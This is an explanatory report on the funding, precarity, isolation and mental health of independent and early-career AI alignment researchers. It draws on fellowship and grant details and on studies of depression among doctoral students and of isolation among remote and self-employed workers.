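# Wellbeing and attrition among independent and early-career alignment researchers

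## Who are independent and early-career alignment researchers, and how are they paid?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. Much of it is experimental work on language models, such as testing them for deception or tracing how a network arrives at an answer. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers security, policy and governance.

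Alignment research is a young field with no standard entry route. Many people enter through a fellowship, a paid, mentored research programme that lasts a few months, and some then continue independently. Independent researchers have no employer or university place and support themselves with a personal grant, a stipend or savings. Early-career researchers are a broader group, from people in their first research training to those with about five years of research work, including fellows, doctoral students and postdocs.

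### From a first course to a first job

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for AI safety work, describe the usual career path in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026): BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS, then a junior research post. BlueDot offers an introductory course, ARENA is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering, and SPAR matches beginners with a mentor for a part-time research project. Pay usually begins at MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London.

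The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to *Summer 2026*, MATS's call for that cohort, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning, accountability and career questions while the mentor oversees the science. Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

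Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, with less mentoring and more independence. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants received one. In 2025, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest cohort were continuing on extensions. Someone who starts at MATS in January 2027 and receives an extension will run out of this funding between October 2027 and spring 2028.

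After a first fellowship, the most straightforward next step is a job at a safety organisation or an AI company. Other people start a doctorate, take a second fellowship elsewhere, apply for a personal grant, or leave. The jobs can be hard to get. Kairos and Constellation say, based on their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations, that a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, adds that organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. A personal grant can help someone learn to work that independently, or at least cover their living costs while they look for a job.

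### Who pays

Fellowship programmes pay their fellows during the fellowship. MATS offers its winter 2027 fellows $19,200 in cash and $24,000 of computing time, plus housing, food and travel. If the cohort runs for twelve weeks, the stipend comes to $1,600 a week. MATS (2026) advertised $5,000 a month for the preceding autumn cohort. Companies have also begun to run fellowships. OpenAI (2026) set up a pilot for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

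The Long-Term Future Fund used to be the obvious place to apply for a personal grant. It opened in 2017 as a pool of donors' money, and most of its managers had other jobs. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant, including those to organisations, was about $42,000. In 2023 the fund's managers described a rule of thumb of offering new and unproven grantees roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry.

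That fund is now closing. Its managers announced in August 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that they were stepping back, partly because other funders now make many similar grants and partly because of legal complications. The fund's lead counted grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds, many of which took up disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share evaluators. Lightcone Commons accepts applications from individuals and plans a funding round about every three months, with $15 million to $25 million in the first.

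The other $0.9 million or so is seed money for a successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which takes applications from individuals at any time and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund is still raising money, but the seed money alone would cover about twenty grants of the old fund's average size. EA Funds also argues that the field already does plenty to develop people and too little to start organisations. A researcher who just wants funding to continue for another six months may apply, but is probably not the kind of applicant EA Funds most wants.

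The other main source is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration, for applicants in any country. The funding has no fixed length. Examples include three months of study for a software engineer, six months for a recent physics PhD who wants to learn interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and a year's sabbatical for a professor. Applicants submit two statements of up to 250 words each, a budget and a CV, and the funder aims to review proposals within six weeks. From May 2026 it evaluated applications jointly with BlueDot for some weeks, but kept the final decision. A second Coefficient Giving scheme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is open to individuals but does not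 primarily fund direct research.

These career grants pay for transitions. Someone who wanted to remain an independent researcher for five years would need ten consecutive six-month grants.

In August, MATS (2026) announced a longer option, the MATS Residency, which will fund up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months and includes a two-year staff researcher track. Residents will also get four to eight weeks of support with their next move. MATS expects applicants to have a substantial body of work, so the residency does little for someone straight out of a first fellowship. The first residents start in early 2027.

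### What a grant leaves out

A grant of $30,000 is worth less than a salary of $30,000. Many countries treat a grant as self-employment income, which the grantee has to declare, according to EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?*. Self-employed people pay the employer's share of social contributions as well as their own, according to *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, and in the United States they may have to buy their own health insurance. *Grantees, how do you structure your finances and career* adds disability cover and retirement savings to these expenses. First-time applicants may not know to ask for enough to cover them.

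A 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* limits how grantees can combine a grant with paid work or other funding. In its example, someone receives $30,000 for six months of full-time study, then takes a part-time job for 20 hours a week during the last two months. By default, the grant period extends to seven months so that the grantee can make up the hours. A grantee who would rather stop at six months returns $5,000. Someone who takes a full-time job returns the money for the remaining months, while someone who joins a paid programme pauses the grant, normally for up to six months. Grantees also can't hold two grants for the same purpose at once, unless the second funder intends to top up the first. These rules are reasonable for a funder that doesn't want to pay twice for the same hours, but they mean that a grantee who wins the next grant early can't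 use the overlap to build savings.

The guidelines cover jobs, courses and other grants but have no clause on illness or sick pay. Under a literal reading, a grantee who falls ill and stops work has discontinued the activity and must return the funding for the unused months. The funder reserves the right to make exceptions and quite possibly would make one here, but the grantee would have to ask.

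Funding also affects whether researchers can get visas, which matters in a field where about half of MATS fellows come from abroad. An employer can often sponsor a work visa, but a personal grant does not come with sponsorship, and even a fellowship at a large company may not qualify. *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic*, an appeal on the donation platform Manifund, concerned a published machine-learning researcher who had been offered a fellowship at the AI company. The fellowship did not meet the criteria for employment, so Anthropic could not sponsor a UK visa, and the researcher needed $4,000 for fees and the health surcharge. MATS provides J-1 exchange visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London, even though it suggests London to people who cannot get a US visa.

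A fellow has a mentor, a research manager, a desk and about a hundred peers. A fellow who moves to a personal grant is still paid but loses the rest unless they arrange it themselves. The least visible of these losses is company. Researchers on wellbeing distinguish isolation, which is having little contact with colleagues, from loneliness, which is feeling a lack of contact. Moving to a grant can easily cause isolation, but whether the person also becomes lonely depends on them and on what else is in their life.

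One advantage of grants is the freedom to change course. Coefficient Giving profiles Bryce Cai, a former startup founder who received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical safety research. Cai dropped the original study plan when an internship came up, and the internship became a full-time job. Cai estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the money. However, funders choose whom to profile, and they leave out people whose grants led nowhere.

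Funding does not renew automatically. Researchers must apply again for each new period and live on their savings while they wait for an answer. The Transformative AI Fund has not yet committed to a response time and has warned that its first months will be bumpy. EA Funds says applicants who cannot secure money in time may take a PhD place or a safer job instead, because "People need to eat and keep the lights on." This dependence on short, uncertain funding that a person has to win repeatedly is called precarity.

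### How many people, and how many places

Nobody has taken a proper census of the field. The closest is a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It covers 115 organisations found through web searches, with the relevant staff at each estimated after a visit to its website. The result is rough. For example, the count lists 10 technical staff at one university centre, but the centre put its own figure at about 18. Because the count covers only organisations, it leaves out almost everyone on personal grants.

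Kairos and Constellation project that there will be 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows across about 20 fellowship programmes in 2026, and about 300 more fellows in non-research programmes. The projection is based on public and private information and on extrapolation from actual data through late 2024. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range, but it appears to repeat this estimate rather than provide a separate one.

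The 1,100 measures staff time at one moment, while the 2,000 to 2,500 counts places over twelve months, most of them short, so the two figures do not show that the field takes in twice its own workforce every year. If every place were full-time and lasted three months, they would add up to 500 to 625 years of work, and some of the programmes are part-time. One person can also fill two places in a year, such as SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer. The 2025 count also seems to leave out fellows, because it gives MATS 20 full-time equivalents in a year when one cohort alone had 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. The figures do support the weaker claim that temporary places are a large part of how people work in this field.

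Most fellowship applicants do not get a place. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned working analysis from May 2026 hosted outside the programme's own website, gives 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS had 98 fellows in the first of these cohorts and made about 120 offers for the second, equal to 6.7% and 5.4% of applications. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, accepts around 3% of applicants and puts the rate at similar programmes at 1 to 5%. Not all MATS applicants were beginners, since between 20% and 28% were at doctoral level in the four cohorts before summer 2026.

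These are odds per application, and people apply to several programmes and then reapply. MATS says it routinely accepts candidates after numerous attempts. Luck also plays a large part. In a companion analysis, MATS (2026), information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but barely predicted how mentors rated them afterwards. Only accepted applicants have ratings, which weakens any such correlation, but a fair number of rejected applicants would probably have done as well as the fellows.

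### Measuring distress and departure

Most figures on mental health in research come from symptom screening, in which respondents fill in a questionnaire and a score that reaches a cut-off counts as a positive. The PHQ-9, which screens for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, and researchers commonly use a cut-off of 10 out of 27. The GAD-7 screens for anxiety in the same way, with seven questions. For a diagnosis, by contrast, a clinician asks how long the symptoms have lasted, how much they interfere with the person's life and what else might explain them.

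The share of people who screen positive for depression can be much higher than the share who have it. In an invented but plausible example, 100 of 1,000 people have depression, and a questionnaire flags 85% of them and 15% of everyone else. It flags 85 people correctly and 135 wrongly, so the survey rate is 22% when the true rate is 10%. Screening is a poor guide to how many people are ill, but it is still useful for comparing groups that answered the same questionnaire with the same cut-off.

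The term "burnout" is used even more loosely. Psychologists use it to mean lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness at work, and they measure it with scored questionnaires. Many surveys instead ask whether respondents have experienced burnout, so one person may mean a bad month and another a collapse that ended a job. These surveys measure how many people apply the word to themselves.

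Attrition can mean leaving a programme, leaving research work, or leaving the field, and the same person can count as a loss under one meaning and a success under another. A doctoral student who quits to join an alignment team at an AI company has left a programme but is still doing research in the field. A MATS fellow who goes on to run operations at a safety nonprofit has left research but stayed in the field. An independent researcher whose grant ends and who takes an ordinary software job has left both research and the field. Retention is the share of an entering group still working in the field at a stated later date, so it would count the first two as retained and the third as gone.

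## Does doctoral study damage mental health, and by how much?

Doctoral students resemble early-career alignment researchers more closely than any other group that health researchers have studied in large numbers. Both groups do research for modest, temporary pay, usually under one senior person, without knowing what job will follow. The match is far from perfect, since a doctorate takes four or five years and comes with a university place. Nobody has followed alignment researchers through medical records, so any conclusions about them from the student evidence are inferences.

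### What the surveys find

Later studies usually start from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier results. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, combined 16 surveys of 23,469 doctoral students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. For anxiety, they combined nine surveys of 15,626 students and estimated 17%.

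Across the surveys behind these averages, depression rates ranged from 10% to 47% and anxiety rates from 4% to 49%. Satinsky and colleagues calculated that the depression rate in another survey of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%, so 24% is a poor guide to any particular university. Some of the spread comes from differences between questionnaires. When Satinsky and colleagues pooled only the surveys that used the PHQ-9, the depression rate fell to 18%. In two surveys that used versions of another questionnaire, the CES-D, the rates were 38% and 47%.

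Newer surveys have not narrowed the range. *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* (Krieger, Cañete-Massé and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,265 doctoral students at the University of Barcelona in 2022. Of those who completed the relevant questionnaires, 46.5% reached the cut-off for depression and 40.6% the one for anxiety. The depression questionnaire, a revised CES-D with twenty items, has a low cut-off. A student who reports sixteen symptoms on only one or two days of the past week reaches it, a level Krieger and colleagues call "subthreshold". In the same survey, 58% of students scored above the neutral point for life satisfaction.

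Vecchio, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating PhD students' wellbeing and mental health*, used screening scales that follow the criteria for specific disorders more closely. They surveyed 352 doctoral students at the University of Pavia in the summer of 2025 and found that 18.5% had met the criteria for a mood disorder in the previous twelve months and 25.0% for an anxiety disorder. Three in five had met the criteria for at least one mental disorder in that period on the same scales, which also cover attention deficit disorder and drug use. That share seems high enough to raise doubts about the scales' cutoffs.

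### Why these figures may be too high

Satinsky and colleagues acknowledge that screening overcounts depression by about a factor of two, but conclude that doctoral students are still worse off than other young adults. Their numbers don't really support this. Halving their 24% estimate for doctoral students gives 12%, while the American estimates they cite for young adults are 13% and 15%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different instruments, but it leaves the size of the excess very uncertain. The 12% does look high compared with the worldwide rate of 5 to 7% that they also cite, but that rate covers people of all ages.

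Surveys are also subject to response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. In Barcelona, about a quarter of the university's 5,007 doctoral students took part, and only 980 completed the depression questionnaire. If students above the cut-off were twice as likely to complete it as everyone else, the true share would be about 30% instead of 46.5%. The bias could also make the measured share too low, since badly depressed students may ignore an email about a wellbeing survey, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

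Even a perfect survey can't show whether doctoral study damages mental health if it measures each student only once. A high rate of depression among doctoral students might mean that the doctorate harms them, or that people prone to depression are more likely to start one. To separate these explanations, researchers need to observe the same people before and after they start, and compare them with similar people who did something else.

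### What Swedish medical records show

Sweden keeps national registers of prescriptions, specialist visits, hospital stays and causes of death, which researchers can link to education records. In *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024) used these registers to follow 3,407 Swedish-born students aged 35 or younger who began a doctorate between 2009 and 2011. They counted a student as depressed in any year when the records showed a depression diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription. This measure misses depressed students who didn't see a doctor, and it includes some who took antidepressants for other reasons.

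By this measure, 6.7% of doctoral students had depression in a given year, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who had not gone on to a doctorate and 7.0% of all Swedes aged 20 to 39. For anxiety, the figures were 5.0%, 4.5% and 6.1%. Doctoral students therefore had somewhat higher rates than other master's graduates, and similar or slightly lower rates than Swedes their age overall.

Many people with symptoms never get treatment, so the 6.7% can't be compared directly with the 24% from surveys. Keloharju and colleagues therefore adjusted their figure upwards. They first multiplied it by 1.2, because an earlier survey of a representative sample of Swedish adults had found about 1.2 times as many people with clinically significant depression as appear in the medical records. They then multiplied by 1.29, the ratio of the rate in the records for adults in general (9.0%) to the rate for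 young adults (7.0%), because young adults may be less likely to seek treatment. The result is 10.4%, or 43% of the survey figure. The same procedure gives about 12% for anxiety, or 72% of the survey figure for anxiety.

The second step may overestimate the rate, because it attributes the whole difference between age groups to treatment, when young adults may simply have less depression. The first step assumes that doctoral students with symptoms are as likely to get treatment as other Swedes who have them. If they are more reluctant, the true rate is higher than 10.4%. In American surveys that Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, only about a quarter of doctoral students who reported mental health problems were receiving treatment.

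Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference rather than survey error. Of the 29 studies in the review, 20 came from the United States and one from Europe, and American doctoral students may be worse off than Swedish ones. Swedish universities formally employ most of their doctoral students, who get paid parental leave and can change supervisors if they fall out. The size of the gap also depends on the questionnaire. When compared with the 18% from PHQ-9 surveys, the Swedish estimate is 58% as large instead of 43%.

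In the surveys that asked, between 2% and 12% of doctoral students reported suicidal thoughts, over periods ranging from two weeks to a year. Keloharju and colleagues found one suicide in records covering 16,965 person-years of doctoral study. One death is too few for a meaningful comparison with other groups, but it suggests that very few students who have such thoughts die by suicide.

### Separating the doctorate from everything else

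The gap between 6.7% and 5.6% could still reflect who chooses to do a doctorate. To test this, Keloharju and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They took the change over time among doctoral students and subtracted the change among a control group of master's graduates who did not start a doctorate.

In a hypothetical example, 4% of each group is in treatment at the start. Five years later, the figure is 9% among doctoral students and 7% among the others. Treatment has risen by five percentage points among doctoral students and three among the others, so the estimated effect of the doctorate is two points. The other three points of the doctoral students' increase would probably have occurred anyway, as people got older and doctors prescribed more.

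The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the doctorate. Nobody can observe that directly, but comparing their trends before the doctorate partly tests it. Keloharju and colleagues found almost no difference between those earlier trends after adjusting for sex, age, school grades and parents' mental health, with an average estimate of 0.02 percentage points.

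The groups diverged after entry. Depression among doctoral students was higher by 0.2 points in the first calendar year, 0.6 in the second, 1.1 in the third, 1.4 in the fourth and 2.4 in the fifth, an average of 1.14. The estimate for anxiety was about half as large, at 0.6 points, and fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

The raw gap in depression was also 1.1 points, so on these estimates all of it developed during the doctorate. An earlier version, *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared* (2022), gave the share as "at least 80%". Both figures make it unlikely that doctoral programmes mainly attract people who are already depressed.

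In *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group and reached a similar conclusion. They found that use of psychiatric medication rose throughout the doctorate, was 40% higher by the fifth year than before the start, and then fell notably. Their working paper of the same title (2024), which gives the details, covers 20,085 people who began a Swedish doctorate between 2006 and 2017, and 306,430 master's graduates of the same sex, age, field and graduation year. Psychiatric medication meant antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs, sleeping pills or sedatives.

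Bergvall and colleagues compared each student with themselves in the year before the doctorate, and used the master's graduates to adjust for the general rise in prescriptions. They also kept dropouts in the sample, so the result does not depend on who finished. The decline after year five coincides with when most students graduate, but prescription rates were still above their starting level seven to ten years after entry.

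The two Swedish studies use partly the same data, so their agreement should count for less than if they came from different countries. It mainly shows that the result holds with a different outcome measure, a larger sample and different statistical choices.

### How 40% and one point can both be true

The 40% increase and the one-point increase are nearly the same finding. The 40% figure sounds much worse because it is a relative increase for the fifth year, while the one-point figure is an absolute increase averaged over all five years.

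The working paper's fifth-year estimate is a 39.5% increase in psychiatric medication use, or 2.5 percentage points, which implies a starting rate of about 6.3%. Out of 1,000 students, about 63 were taking medication before the doctorate and about 88 by the fifth year, leaving aside the general rise in prescriptions.

Keloharju and colleagues attribute 2.4 percentage points of their students' 9.1% fifth-year depression rate to the doctorate. Without those points, the rate would have been 6.7%, so the doctorate raised it by about 36%. Expressed as relative increases, the two studies' estimates are only a few percentage points apart.

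The distinction matters when Bergvall and colleagues compare doctoral study with the sudden death of a parent. Among people with a master's degree, such a death raised the use of psychiatric medication by 28% in the same year, and use returned to its earlier level by the second year after the death. Bergvall and colleagues correctly describe the effect of a doctorate as larger in relative terms and longer lasting. But the bereaved group started from a higher rate, and its 28% increase was 3 percentage points. In the year of the death, bereavement led more people per thousand to need medication than a fifth year of doctoral study did. The comparison is better evidence of how long the effect lasts than of how severe it is.

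### Illness or a greater readiness to seek help?

Prescription rates depend on whether people see a doctor as well as on whether they are ill. If doctoral students learn where to get help, or if their colleagues talk openly about therapy and medication, prescriptions could rise without anyone feeling worse. This is probably the most serious alternative explanation for the Swedish results.

Bergvall and colleagues tested in several ways whether the increase reflected a greater willingness to seek care, most importantly by looking at hospital admissions. People hospitalized for a mental disorder are usually so unwell that a slightly greater willingness to see a doctor matters less. Admissions rose after the start of the doctorate, by proportionally more than prescriptions did, and fell again about five years later. However, only 0.23% of future students were in hospital for a mental disorder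 in the year before they started, which would be around 46 people in the full sample. Even doubling that rate would add less than a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate is therefore imprecise, but the increase is hard to explain by care-seeking alone.

They also looked at other medicines. If students had simply become more willing to see doctors, prescriptions of all kinds should have risen by similar amounts. Several did rise, but considerably less than those for psychiatric drugs. The rise in respiratory drugs came from sedative antihistamines, which Swedish doctors now prescribe mainly for anxiety. The main analysis left these antihistamines out, so it may slightly understate the effect.

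The timing also suggests a change in health. Medication use fell after the fifth year, although people who had learned how to get a prescription would still know how after graduating. A change in attitudes that lasted only during the doctorate could also produce this pattern, but that seems less likely than a change in health.

Other explanations also had little support. Master's graduates who did not start a doctorate showed no increase in psychiatric medication after graduating, so leaving university does not seem to be the cause. Doctoral students' parents were about as likely to take psychiatric medication as other graduates' parents (48% against 49%), which is some evidence against an inherited vulnerability. Bergvall and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a hidden vulnerability that the stress of a doctorate brings out, though for a student deciding whether to start, this would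 still be a harm of the doctorate.

The case for a causal effect is fairly strong, although the 2025 abstract uses the more cautious term "relationship" for the link between doctoral study and the use of mental health care. The mechanism is much less clear. "We don't know exactly why PhD studies have this effect," Bergvall told the University of Gothenburg for *Sharp Increase in Psychiatric Medication Among PhD Students*, suggesting isolation, high pressure and low control as possible causes.

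### A smaller effect in New Zealand

In *A Longitudinal Study of Mental Wellbeing in Students in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Winter, Riordan and colleagues (2021) also measured people before and after they started a doctorate, but found much less cause for concern. They used a national survey of people who completed a university qualification in 2011, with a follow-up in 2014. By then, 269 had entered a doctorate and 4,230 were not studying. Both times, participants answered 14 questions about how they had felt over the past two weeks, for a total score between 14 and 70.

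Based on earlier surveys, the researchers expected doctoral students' wellbeing to fall by about one standard deviation, or 7.8 points on this scale, relative to people who did not enter a doctorate. The two groups started level in 2011, and by 2014 the doctoral students were 0.17 standard deviations behind, or about 1.3 points. Their wellbeing had fallen by 0.1 standard deviations, or less than one point, and the uncertainty range easily includes no change. The other group's wellbeing had improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations.

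Winter and colleagues conclude that a marked drop in wellbeing is not inevitable. That seems right, and it contradicts the most alarming surveys, but it is compatible with the Swedish findings. The follow-up came at most about three years after entry, while the largest effect in Sweden came in the fifth year. The sample of 269 is also too small to reveal an effect the size of Sweden's. An increase of two and a half percentage points would mean about seven more people becoming ill, which can leave the average wellbeing score almost unchanged.

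New Zealand's programmes may also be easier to get through. They involve little coursework, the median student finishes in about four years, and about 80% complete, compared with 66% in Europe. Winter and colleagues point out that good mental health could contribute to these completion rates as well as result from them.

Both countries' results depend on how the control group fared. If their peers' lives are improving, doctoral students can end up worse off than they would have been without the doctorate, even if they feel no worse than before. In New Zealand, a good part of the gap between students and the control group arose this way.

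### Which students, and on what kind of funding?

Some students are much more likely than others to start psychiatric medication during a doctorate. Bergvall and colleagues found that, among students who had taken none in the year before, women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start. Students with an earlier history of psychiatric medication were 2.84 times as likely to start as those without one. Students aged 31 or over at entry were at least 1.5 times as likely to start as those under 26.

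This does not mean that the doctorate harms these groups more. Women were already more likely than men to take psychiatric medication before the doctorate, and prescription rates rose by similar amounts for both sexes after entry. Because men started from a lower rate, their proportional increase was, if anything, larger. Keloharju and colleagues compared the effect across twenty pairings of subgroup and outcome and found only two statistically significant differences: anxiety rose more among women and in the hard sciences, which include mathematics and computing. Chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty comparisons, so the evidence for their recommendation of targeted support for these students is weak. They found no consistent sign that more competitive programmes did more damage.

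Medicine and health sciences were the only area where Bergvall and colleagues found no increase in medication. *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students* (Dumic, Lovrincevic Pavlovic and Miskulin, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of these fields and concluded that burnout and distress are widespread. In one study it cites, 53% of doctoral students in medicine reported moderate or high burnout. These findings are compatible, because distress can be high without having increased during the PhD. In Sweden, 9% of these students were already taking psychiatric medication before they started, compared with 4% in engineering. Bergvall and colleagues also compared them with other graduates in the same fields, many of whom presumably had stressful hospital jobs.

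For alignment researchers, the most relevant comparison is between kinds of funding. During the study period, some Swedish doctoral students had employment contracts and others lived on scholarships or outside grants, which were often tax-exempt and came without social insurance. Bergvall and colleagues found no higher risk among the grant-funded students. Students employed by companies had a 28% lower risk than those employed by universities, possibly because they worried less about their next job, although companies may also hire people who were already at lower risk.

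This is mild evidence that lacking an employment contract does little harm by itself. It doesn't show that living on grants is harmless for independent researchers, because the Swedish grant holders still had a supervisor, a department and a degree to work towards.

Duration probably matters as well. In Keloharju and colleagues' estimates, the effect on depression was close to zero in the first year and only became statistically significant in the third. If alignment research follows a similar pattern, a fellowship of ten or twelve weeks would add very little to the risk of depression, and several years of consecutive grants would be the greater concern. Counting cases within one programme would not show whether it does, because in a cohort of 98, the size of MATS's in summer 2025, even the full fifth-year effect would mean only two or three more people with depression.

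## What does isolation do to researchers?

Unlike the Swedish grant holders, independent researchers often have neither a supervisor nor a department. Evidence on how this affects them again has to come from similar groups: isolated doctoral students, employees who work from home, and people who leave a job to become self-employed.

### What doctoral students report

*Understanding the mental health of doctoral researchers* (Hazell, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 52 studies and sorted the suspected causes of poor mental health by the amount and type of evidence for each. Only two risk factors, isolation and being female, had support from several studies and from both statistics and interviews. Four protective factors met the same standard: social support, a good relationship with the supervisor, self-care, and seeing the doctorate as a process of learning.

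This ranking reflects how many studies point to a factor, not how large its effect is. For isolation, the review's main text cites one quantitative study, a survey of 835 nursing doctoral students in the United States in which isolation strongly predicted stress. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews. Hazell and colleagues also counted several things as isolation, including having few social connections, feeling isolated and working physically apart from others, so the review can't show whether the harm comes from a lack of contact or from loneliness.

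Across the pooled studies that measured both stress and support, the correlation was −0.24. Students with more support tended to be less stressed, but differences in support would account for only about 6% of the variation in stress. Stress could also be the cause of low support, since stressed people may withdraw from friends or find them less helpful.

The underlying studies are mostly weak. Only four of the 52 had a control group, and in three of those the controls were other students. On a 23-point scale of reporting quality, the quantitative studies averaged 16 and ranged from 0 to 22. Even the review's main finding, that doctoral students are far more stressed than the general population, is shaky, because it depends heavily on six studies that compared students' scores on an older questionnaire with those of American adults in 1983. In the three studies that used a newer version, with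 comparison figures from 2009, the gap was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

The evidence consistently links researchers' mental health to their relationships. A later British survey, *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* (Berry, Niven and Hazell, 2021), again found social factors among the predictors of depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Isolation is therefore a good candidate for a cause, but nobody has measured its effect on researchers with nearly the precision of the Swedish records.

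### Demands, control and support

Occupational psychologists often analyse work stress using the job demands-control-support model, which grew out of Robert Karasek's research in the 1970s. Demands are the parts of a job that require sustained effort, such as a heavy workload or a fast pace. Control is the worker's say over how to do the job, including when to take breaks and which skills to use. Support is help from colleagues and managers.

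The model predicts the most strain in jobs with high demands, low control and little support. An example is a call-centre worker who must take the next call immediately, can't choose when to rest and rarely speaks to a colleague. A senior surgeon may face higher demands but has much more control and the support of a team. In one version of the model, demands, control and support each affect strain separately. In another, control and support also reduce the effect of high demands.

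A grant-funded independent researcher has a lot of control over the work but very little over whether the income continues. *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on work and loneliness, links autonomy to lower loneliness, so control over the work may offer some protection. Support is usually low. Demands are harder to rate, because nobody sets a deadline but nobody defines how much work is enough either. Questionnaires tend to measure pace and workload, so a researcher who spends every afternoon wondering whether the project is a mistake might score quite low on demands. On this model, independent research is not the worst kind of job, and its most obvious weakness is low support.

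*Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students* (Levecque, Anseel and colleagues, 2017) examined demands and control among 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders, Belgium. It classified students with at least four of twelve symptoms as at risk of a psychiatric disorder, and 32% met that threshold. Each one-point increase on a four-point scale of demands was associated with 65% higher odds of being at risk. For a student with average risk, the probability would rise from 32% to about 44%. With one more point of control, it would instead fall to about 23%.

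Hands-off supervision had a smaller association with distress. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of how hands-off the supervisor was came with 8% higher odds of milder distress (at least two symptoms), so the odds were about 60% higher at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Students with inspiring supervisors were less distressed, while controlling supervision had no clear association with distress. This is mildly worrying for independent researchers, who usually have hands-off supervision or none.

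Students on personal scholarships had 41% higher odds of being at risk than assistant lecturers, and students paid from a research project had 35% higher odds. The lecturers may have had unusually good positions, which would explain both gaps without any particular problem with personal grants.

These results come from a single survey with a 33% response rate, and distressed students may judge their workload and supervisor more harshly. Levecque and colleagues also did not measure contact with peers, but *Job stress and loneliness among desk workers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 13,468 people in Japan, measured support from co-workers. Among remote workers, those with poor support from co-workers had about four times the odds of loneliness, and those with poor support from supervisors had two and a half times the odds. Working remotely at least four days a week was associated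 with only 23% higher odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Lonely people may underrate their colleagues' support, but these results suggest that working at home matters less for loneliness than support from co-workers and supervisors.

### What happens when people leave the office

Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. *Remote work frequency and loneliness among United Kingdom employees* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) compared each of 7,601 employees at different times, using two rounds of a national survey between 2021 and 2024. People were slightly lonelier when they worked at home more. Going from never to always working at home went with an increase of about 0.18 points on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

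That is a small change, and something else, such as a house move, could have caused both the home working and the loneliness. The association almost disappeared among people who posted on social media every day, although this only just reached statistical significance. Chen and colleagues left out the self-employed. A remote employee still has a manager, team meetings and colleagues to message, so moving to independent research probably removes more contact than moving to home working does.

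The best evidence on self-employed people concerns strain and general mental health. *A fresh look at self-employment, stress and health* compares British employees who became self-employed with similar people who stayed in their jobs. Among those who became self-employed, only men's mental health improved. It improved because work became less of a strain, but returned to its earlier level within four years. People with poorer mental health were more likely to become self-employed, so a one-off survey of independent workers would probably overstate how much distress independent work causes.

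*The psychological strain of becoming self‑employed* (2024) reports a similar pattern in British data, with an early improvement in anxiety and depression that tapers off. Employees who changed employers improved at least as much, so a good part of the benefit may come from leaving the old job.

Most self-employed people have customers, who provide social contact and a sign of whether the work is good. Independent researchers often have neither, so they may fare worse than other self-employed people. But if their experience follows the same pattern, their first few months will be unusually pleasant. Someone who quits a software job for a six-month grant may therefore have to decide whether to apply for another before finding out what independent research is normally like.

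### Daily life as an independent researcher

One researcher used a small grant to try independent alignment research for two months, spending a week or two on each open problem. They loved the freedom and wanted to continue. But they found it hard to choose a problem and to decide when to abandon it, and they had nobody to tell them whether they had done enough work in a day. After a month at home, they took a desk in a local office used by people with similar interests and found it made a big difference. Their next grant application failed, and they signed up to deliver food to cover the rent.

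Other people find independent research much harder. In a 2024 alumni survey by MATS, one respondent called being an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome", but credited the connections they had made at MATS with making it more bearable. Another had found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators.

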